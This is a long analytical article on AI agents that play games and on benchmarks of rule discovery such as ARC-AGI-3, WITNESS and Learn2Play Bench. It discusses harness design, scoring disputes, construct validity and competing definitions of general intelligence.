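Learning from such recordings invites a simple shortcut. In over 90% of steps the player was doing the same thing as in the step before, so a network could predict most actions by repeating the last one. The developers therefore gave the $k$-th step of an unchanged action a weight of

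$$\omega = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

in the training loss. A new action counts fully, its first repetition counts half and the next one a quarter. This lowered accuracy on recorded play from 59% to 47%, but raised accuracy on the steps where the player changed action from 12% to 39%. Success on combat tasks in Minecraft rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

*Game-TARS* reports about twice the success rate of earlier agents in Minecraft, but its agent had trained on a large amount of Minecraft, and only the tasks and starting positions were new. The developers also tested the agent on four browser games that were absent from training, and gave it their basic rules in the prompt. It did better than novice players in two of them and came close in most of the rest.

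This comparison used the agent's best score from five runs and the best score among at least four people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above it. Using the best scores therefore helped both sides about equally, but the result reflects unusually good runs and is weak evidence about typical ones. The game also paused while the agent computed each action, but presumably not while people chose theirs.

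In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, the agent scored higher than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map. None of those models is the agent without its game training, so the comparison can't isolate what the other games contributed. A Minecraft experiment comes closer. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%, and adding general image-and-text data and records of other computer tasks raised it to 72%. This is good evidence that training on other games helps with a game the agent has already trained on.

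These agents' scores are hard to compare because the tests differ in what was new to the agent, how much it could learn during the test, and what baseline it was measured against.

| Agent | Held-out unit | Adaptation allowed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Four tasks, one of them an Atari game | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The same network trained from scratch |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformers | Five Atari games | Fine-tuning on recorded play | Networks trained from scratch |
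| XLand agents | New worlds and games in the same simulator | None in the main test | Other agents trained in XLand |
| AdA | New tasks and rules in the same simulator | Several attempts, with weights fixed | People |
| SIMA | One commercial game at a time | None | An agent trained only on that game |
| SIMA 2 | ASKA and a version of Minecraft | None in the main test | The first SIMA |
| *Game-TARS*, browser games | Four games | None, but the prompt gave the rules | Novice players and GPT-5 |
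| *Game-TARS*, ViZDoom | Four maps of an unseen game | None | General-purpose models |
| NitroGen | Two commercial games, one at a time | Fine-tuning on recorded play | The same network trained from scratch |

### Controls carry over further than knowledge of a game

NitroGen's results suggest that combat and movement skills transfer better than skills specific to one game. A larger 2026 study, *Scaling in Games* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tested this directly by further training existing models on game data in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the number of different game worlds and the size of the model. According to Luo and colleagues, more data improved play in the training worlds, while a greater variety of worlds improved transfer to related ones, but neither helped much in worlds very different from those used in training.

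Training also had two phases. Early on, models improved in many worlds at once, including distant ones, apparently because they were learning to use the interface. For instance, an agent that has learned how far a mouse movement turns the camera can use this in most 3D games. Later improvements came from learning about particular worlds, and these carried over to related worlds but not to distant ones.

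Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, tried to put a number on how far apart two games are. They trained a small model on two or three browser games by having it learn from hand-written game-playing programs, then tested it on games it had not played. Their distance is the average of two differences, one in the actions available and one in how the game responds:

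$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{act}} + d_{\text{dyn}})$$

| Set of training games | New game | Distance | Gain in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Core Ball | 0.466 | 19.8 |
| A | GeoDash | 0.502 | 7.7 |
| A | Chrome Dino | 0.596 | 3.9 |
| B | Doodle Jump | 0.232 | 25.4 |
| B | Pac-Man | 0.339 | 12.7 |

Within each set, the gain shrank as the distance grew. The pattern does not hold across the two sets, since the gain was smaller on Pac-Man than on Core Ball even though Pac-Man was closer to its training games. Five games are also too few to separate the effect of distance from other differences between the games.

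The model completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs on GeoDash and 24 of 30 on Doodle Jump, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. To check whether it was just pressing buttons in a learned rhythm, Yi and colleagues showed it only the first frame of each game. Its successes fell to 1 and 0, so it had been responding to what happened on the screen. But its best progress on GeoDash, 58.0%, was slightly below the strongest alternative's 59.6%.

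What an agent carries over to a new game may depend on how its training recordings were made. *Game2Player* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to turn web games into 568 practice environments, then recorded hand-coded programs and vision-language models playing in them. It reports that training on the resulting 307 hours of play raised a model's average progress on GameWorld, a separate set of games, from 30.0% to 53.1%. Recordings of the vision-language models improved scores much more efficiently on the project's own test, which used the same format. Recordings of the programs gave the best results on GameWorld, probably because their precisely timed key presses are useful in other games too.

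Many tests pause the game while the agent thinks, which makes timing matter less. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, an agent whose first stage of training used about 2,400 hours of gameplay. On four public benchmarks, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 points with pauses and 17.6 without, while Gamer's much smaller model scored 33.9 and 29.5. Practice on games had therefore helped Gamer act in time, an advantage that does not show up when the game pauses.

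Training on many games can also help a network learn a new game's rules faster, even if it doesn't teach the network those rules in advance. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested this with world models, networks that predict what a game will show next after each action. The researchers trained the models on between 2 and 20 games and tested them on five others. Before training on the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of frames exactly. After training on 1,000 recorded steps of people playing these games, the model first trained on 2 games predicted 26.8% of frames exactly, and the one first trained on 20 predicted 35.3%.

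The variety of games seems to have mattered more than the amount of play. With a similar amount of data, training on two recordings from each of 20 games gave 34.0% accuracy, against 29.2% for training on all the recordings from 4 games. Each model was trained only once, and the researchers developed the adaptation method while looking at the same five games, so the accuracies may be too high. People also supplied the 1,000 steps, whereas an agent that has to work out a new game alone, as language models do in unfamiliar puzzle games, must first find actions that reveal the rules.

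## Can general-purpose models work out an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions in March 2026 and explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo key and a click. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to send its moves, so the model has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

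The games are turn-based, so they do not test reaction speed. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine several rules. To rule out success by luck, the designers checked that a million random moves could not solve any level after the first.

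Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. Both private sets are harder than the public one, and few of their rules appear in the public games. The test therefore holds out many individual rules as well as whole games.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, so, as with ARC-AGI-2, a typical person could not necessarily solve them all. Everyone who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 attempts at another, bp35, succeeded.

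### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves a model uses with the number people needed. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model completes it in $a$ moves, the level scores

$$s = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. Thinking between moves does not count. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed the level by their number of moves and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two.

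ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current cap as 1.15. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the accompanying text gives 1.15.) At launch the cap was 1, so a single slow level kept a player below 100% however well they did on the rest. The original baseline was the second-best player's result, which could depend on luck. ARC Prize estimates that changing both rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

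Later levels count for more. The score for a game is an average weighted by level number $l$, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l\,\text{completed}} l}{\sum_l l},\ \frac{\sum_l l\,s_l}{\sum_l l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the human baseline on the first two, takes twice as many moves on the third and never completes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

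$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{3.75}{15} = 25\%$$

This score of 25% is below the 40% (6/15) maximum for completing three levels. But a model that finished all five levels in twice the baseline number of moves would also score 25%, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model got stuck partway or finished every level slowly.

Very low scores are easier to interpret. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so every completed level scores at least 4%. A model with a total below 1% therefore completed less than a quarter of the levels, weighted by level number.

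### From under 1% to 62.7%

All the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The next generation also scored below 1% at first, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
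| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

By November, GPT-6.2 had scored above 95%, a level that Astra reached only with the Provider Adapter.

The two columns differ in the harness. ARC Prize's own harness, now called the Standard harness, gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. A model can keep notes between moves, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the private reasoning between moves and, when the record becomes too long, replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction).

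The difference matters because a model may learn something at move 20 that it needs at move 200. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
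|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Most of the gap between the harnesses therefore came from what the model could retain rather than how long it reasoned before each move.

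### The dispute over memory

OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the reasoning behind GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier moves, so the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

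OpenAI argues that a test without these settings understates what its models can do, because the settings are standard in its products and match how it trains the models. The experiment supports this, since both runs used the same model weights.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But its co-founder François Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He objects to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now publishes results for the two harnesses separately.

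Neither harness measures the model alone. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, although it puts models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage. The Provider Adapter shows what customers can achieve with ordinary settings. Comparing scores across harnesses or sets of games can mislead. For example, the claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2% compares Sol's score on the easier public games with Opus 5's score on private games. Astra's 99.9% is often compared with Sol's 7.8%, but the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and a better harness cannot explain it.

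### Harnesses built for the games

A harness can also supply a strategy. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

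*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that a specially built harness works on games its designers have seen but not on others. The example doesn't quite support that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games used to build the harness, and it helped with one but not the other. BP35 may simply be harder, since only one in seven human attempts succeeded, compared with half on TR87.

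The result is stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send its moves correctly, because otherwise it could not have scored 97.1% on any game. Scores on public games are weak evidence of ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that replays moves recorded from people and scores 100% on every public game.

### What holds models back?

A model can fail at an unfamiliar game because it misreads the board, doesn't discover the rules or can't plan a solution. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. Ning and several of the others work at the company Fleet AI. The team built puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and when the player submits an invalid path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The player knows from the outset that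 the task is to draw a path, so there is less to discover than in ARC-AGI-3.

The researchers tested 18 models on 17 private games, each with 20 levels. Their harness described the board in text, listed recent attempts and kept a memory where the model could record possible rules, but it did not let the model run code. Each model played every game five times, for a possible total of 1,700 levels, counting repeats. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of them. A run ended at the first unsolved level, so the other 76% includes levels it never attempted. On average, Fable 5 solved about five of the 20 levels in a run, reaching roughly the point where the games stop introducing rules and move to larger grids.

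The researchers' main score is similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but it covers only the first five levels of each game. The researchers' baseline is the average number of moves used by colleagues who had not seen the rules. The score depended heavily on the harness.

| Harness | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Researchers' harness, with the raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
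| Researchers' harness, with the board as text | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Prime-Agent, which can run code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

Describing the board in text barely changed Opus 5's score but more than doubled the scores of the other three models, so reading the grid was a serious problem for them but not for Opus 5. The ranking also changed, with Kimi K3 behind Opus 4.8 on the raw grid but ahead of it with the text description.

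With code, the models could generate many paths and submit them until the game accepted one. When Ning and colleagues excluded levels where code had submitted three or more candidate paths in a single turn, Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 55.3. When they counted only levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code, it fell to 4.4. Most of the solutions therefore came from programs, so a high score in this setting is not direct evidence that the model understood the rules. The 4.4 is not an estimate of how Opus 5 would do without access to code, because the model had no reason to avoid using it.

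The researchers then gave models the rules of eight other games, in a separate test with different settings. With the rules, Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved the first five levels in all 40 runs. General advice of the same length raised the score only to 63.6, so discovering the rules was Opus 5's main difficulty on these levels. The smaller Qwen model scored 8.0 without help, 9.1 with the general advice and 10.1 with the rules, so it struggled to plan valid paths even when it had the rules.

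### Can models learn to discover rules?

Ning and colleagues trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 22 games, rewarding it mainly for each level it solved. None of the rules in the private games appeared in training. Its score on those games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 level slots, up from 67. These scores are lower than those in the table because the researchers turned off the model's extended thinking. The trained model also did better on a public set of games, both on those that combined familiar rules in new ways and on those with entirely new rules. A smaller model, with nine billion weights, did not improve under the same training.

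The private games use the same engine, controls and kind of task as the training games, so the model could have improved on them by learning to draw paths efficiently and respond to rejected ones, without becoming better at discovering rules elsewhere. The researchers therefore also tested it on four outside benchmarks, where its average score rose by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2).

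| Outside test | What it measures | Gain (points) | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Deciphering invented codes | 4.8 | Yes |
| WILT | Choosing experiments that rule out hypotheses | 2.3 | Yes |
| PhysGym | Discovering physical laws by experiment | 3.4 | No, its lower end is at zero |
| Failing-to-Falsify | Seeking evidence against one's own hypothesis | 6.1 | No |

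These tests don't involve drawing paths on a grid, so familiarity with the controls can't explain the gain. It is small, but it is reasonably good evidence that some of what the model learned was more general. It is less certain that hiding the rules caused the gain. Training an identical model on the same games with the rules stated would be a good test.

### Learning over repeated attempts

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on their first encounter with each game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve when they play the same game several times. Its 20 purpose-written text games have hidden rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, an agent that relied on what it knew about offices would do badly, because the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch and hard work achieves nothing.

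Each agent played 5 or 10 rounds of a game, with its weights fixed. The researchers ran all the models in OpenCode, a harness that lets the models save files and run calculations. They measured learning as the difference between average scores in the first and last few rounds.

| Player | Average of best scores | Average score | Gain over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
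| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points over time when the harness kept the full record of earlier rounds, but fell slightly, by 5.1 points, in a simpler harness that discarded everything between rounds. Summarising the record did not always help. In a game about making gems, after one combination of ingredients failed, one system added a rule against many similar combinations, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record was the best method for Kimi K3, but some summarising methods scored higher for Opus 5.

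In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from round to round while the rules stay the same. Repeating successful moves no longer works, so the agent needs to have learned something about the rules. Li and colleagues compared fixed and changing versions of the same games and found that agents can learn more slowly when the details change, with a larger drop for weaker models. Agents therefore still learn to some extent when the details change, but some of their improvement on fixed games probably comes from remembering what worked in one situation.

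An agent can work out a game's rules correctly and still play badly. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but planned so poorly that a later guest had nowhere to stay.

Li and colleagues report that the top human players beat the best agent. This is true of peak scores, but the researchers picked those players for their high peaks, which favours the humans. Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than even the best human player, 61.0 to 53.5.

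### How much experience does one rule take?

An agent can also learn a new game by updating its weights as it plays. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* measures how quickly a network learns each of 69 rules, or mechanics, in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games this way. A mechanic might be that stepping on a certain tile rotates a piece. Each time the network sees a mechanic operate counts as one exposure.

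The network predicts the next screen, checks its prediction against what happened, and then adjusts its weights. Measuring accuracy over the whole screen would be misleading, because copying the previous screen already gets 98.8% of the cells right. The researchers therefore counted only the set of cells $C_m$ that mechanic $m$ changed:

$$\mathrm{acc}_m = \frac{\text{cells in } C_m \text{ predicted correctly}}{\text{all cells in } C_m}$$

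A mechanic counted as learned from the point when this accuracy reached 80% and stayed there. The network learned four in five mechanics, half of them within about 80 exposures. An identical network that could not update its weights learned about one in seven.

Practice on other games again helped mainly by making learning more effective. Accuracy before the first exposure was 3.7%, but across all exposures it averaged 69.1% for the network that had practised on other games and 35.0% for one that started from random weights. Improvement on a mechanic also depended on training on examples of it. When the researchers left those examples out of the updates, accuracy stayed close to that of the network with fixed weights.

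Eighty exposures is a lot for a game whose opening level people may finish in fewer than five moves. Those exposures came from recordings of people playing, but when the researchers used the network to guide a simple exploring program, the program's ARC-AGI-3 score tripled. Better prediction therefore helps in actual play, although finding the goal remains a separate problem.

### Practice on the format or broader reasoning?

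The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the same harness may mean that models became better at working out unfamiliar systems in general, or that their developers trained them on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from such training, but it cannot inspect how companies train their models. Keeping the games private doesn't stop companies from training models on thousands of similar ones. Witness used ARC Prize's own software to build such games and generated many of them automatically, which shows that they are easy to produce.

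If general ability explained the whole rise, Astra should beat earlier models by a similar margin on other tests of rule discovery. On Learn2Play Bench, its average score was 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That benchmark's games use text and look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, so this is good evidence that part of the progress is general.

The comparison with Opus 5 is less favourable.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
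|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's own harness | 62.7 | 30.2 |
| Witness, first five levels | 27.6 | 30.6 |
| Witness, all 20 levels | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Learn2Play Bench, average score | 56.1 | 53.8 |

Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but about the same on the other two tests. We would expect this if Astra had practised more on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but the tests' different harnesses could also explain it. With ARC Prize's harness, a model must decide which notes to keep, whereas the Witness harness supplies a record of attempts and a place to store rules. If Astra is unusually good at keeping notes, a harness that organises every model's memory would hide that advantage.

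Ning and colleagues ran Opus 5 with a minimal harness similar to ARC Prize's, and it scored 11.3. They did not run Astra this way, but doing so would help to explain its lead on ARC-AGI-3. If Astra also scored close to 11.3, that would suggest that much of the lead is specific to those games. A score twice as high would suggest that the lead comes from a more general skill, such as keeping better notes.

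## How far do these scores support a claim of general competence?

Even if Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 came from a general skill, such as keeping good notes, that would not show that it could run a small company's accounts. Inferring that from a game score takes several steps, each of which needs an assumption that the score alone does not support.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, because nobody can observe intelligence directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test. A spelling test score, for example, may be good evidence of spelling ability but poor evidence of intelligence.

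Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, proposed writing out the reasoning from score to conclusion and checking each inference separately. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted this approach to machine learning. For Astra, the reasoning might look like this:

| Inference | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, from the score to similar items | Astra would do about as well on other games made in the same way | The games are a random sample of such games, there are enough of them, and Astra did not train on them |
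| Conceptualisation, from similar items to an ability | Astra can work out how unfamiliar systems behave | The games cover the main parts of this ability, success requires it, and the scoring rule reflects it |
| Extrapolation, from the ability to tasks of other kinds | Astra can learn a company's accounting system | The ability works as well outside games, and the new task needs little else |

(Freiesleben and Zezulka put extrapolation before conceptualisation, because they use results on other benchmarks as evidence about the ability.) Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, it doesn't matter how strong the others are.

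According to Messick, a test can misrepresent an ability by leaving out important parts of it or by letting something irrelevant affect the score. A musician who already knows the piece set for a sight-reading exam will score too high, and a poor reader may score too low on a written test of another subject. Practice on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would make a model's score too high in the same way as the musician's. It is harder to say whether a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning makes the score too low, because that depends on whether memory is part of the ability being tested.

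Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet to show how a scoring rule can give misleading scores. The original competition gave a network credit if the correct label was among its five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a network that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" got full marks, while one that guessed "standard schnauzer", "mailbox" and three other labels that would suit a picture of a dog in a street got no marks. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

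Some researchers conclude from results such as those on ImageNetV2 that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which networks classify images better, but not of how accurate a network will be on other images. Six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained networks on ImageNot, a dataset with different images. Such evidence is enough to track progress in computer vision but not to claim general competence, because the best model in a ranking may still be too inaccurate to use.

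### What 20 wins out of 20 can show

Even generalisation to similar items is less certain than a perfect score suggests. Suppose an agent wins all 20 held-out games in a test. If its true success rate on games of this kind is $p$, the probability of 20 wins is $p^{20}$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$p^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If the agent wins all 20 games, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least about 86%, so it could still lose about one new game in seven. If it had lost one of the 20, the lower bound would be about 78%. To show a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it would have to win 59 games out of 59.

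Repeated runs of one game are not new games, just as several versions of one question are not independent questions. If the 20 wins came from playing five games four times each, and runs of the same game always had the same result, the lower bound would be only $0.05^{1/5}$, or about 55%. Results usually vary somewhat between runs. With $m$ runs of each game and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs of the same game, $N$ runs carry about as much information as

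$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Witness, the set of path-drawing puzzles, tested each model five times on 17 games. If the correlation were 0.5, those 85 runs would be worth about 28.

These calculations also assume that the researchers drew the games at random, and the result applies only to the population they drew from. ARC Prize designed its own games and kept those that at least two people could finish, so a high score is evidence of how well a system would do on other games that the same designers would make and keep. Adding more of these games would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to commercial strategy games or problems at work.

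### How benchmarks define and test their constructs

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks address such questions. The study started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them using keywords and a language model. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

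| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose test items only by random sampling | 7.0% |

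Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

Another 12.3% of benchmarks used only readily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

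The review counts what papers report, and a badly documented benchmark may still be a good one. Some of the judgements were also difficult, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review does not cover newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. Still, its results show that, at least until 2024, papers often published benchmark scores without the evidence needed to interpret them as measures of an ability.

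### Two definitions of general intelligence

Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it by breadth of performance, as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They had examined more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In their example, if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

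The formal version adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, counting simple environments more than complicated ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

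Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can change how two agents compare.

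The weighting can also favour narrow agents. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that earned full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others would score 0.125. An all-rounder that earned half the reward in the simplest and full reward in the others would score 0.095. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) reports that the researcher Ben Goertzel prefers to define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

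*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula works for a smaller set of environments. With a limited set of games, it becomes a weighted average that researchers can calculate. But they have to choose the games and weights, and the score covers only those games.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects more generally to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having little ability to learn new ones. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula is

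$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system already has when it starts a task, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty increases as test situations go further beyond the training situations. If two systems start with 100 units of priors and reach the same skill on the same task, one after 100 units of experience and the other after 1,900, the first is ten times as efficient. The full formula also gives each task a value. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) interprets the definition as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that learning requires.

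This definition is also hard to apply, because there is no practical way to measure a large model's priors and experience in common units. Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for building tests and does not claim that it is the only correct one.

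François Chollet's conditions for a test of intelligence limit what scores on his own ARC puzzles can show. He says the test should assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, and that researchers should not use it on systems with more extensive priors. A language model trained on the web clearly has more, so by his standard its score on ARC-AGI-2 measures skill at the puzzles but not intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, which measures efficiency within a game but does not account for what the model learned beforehand.

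A model could therefore have broad skills but learn inefficiently. The skills may be enough for an employer who wants a particular job done. Efficient learning matters more if the job changes in ways the model's training did not cover.

### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Since neither definition provides a practical measurement, some researchers start from benchmark scores and try to infer the abilities behind them. A latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error:

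$$B_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik} F_{kj} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is the score of model $j$ on test $i$, $F_{kj}$ is how much of ability $k$ the model has, and $L_{ik}$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability.

Size complicates this for language models, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. If size accounts for half of the variation in each of two abilities, and the other halves are unrelated, the abilities will have a correlation of 0.5. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, therefore adds size to the model:

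$$F_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \varepsilon_{kj}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of weights in model $j$. Each ability can now grow with size at its own rate, and two models of the same size can still differ.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 language models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary latent factor model produced one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's model produced three main ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the single general ability is best explained as a proxy for the size of the language models.

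His results only partly support that conclusion. He also changed the scale of the scores, to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%. When he made only this change and gave the model no information about size, it produced almost the same three abilities, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant ability.

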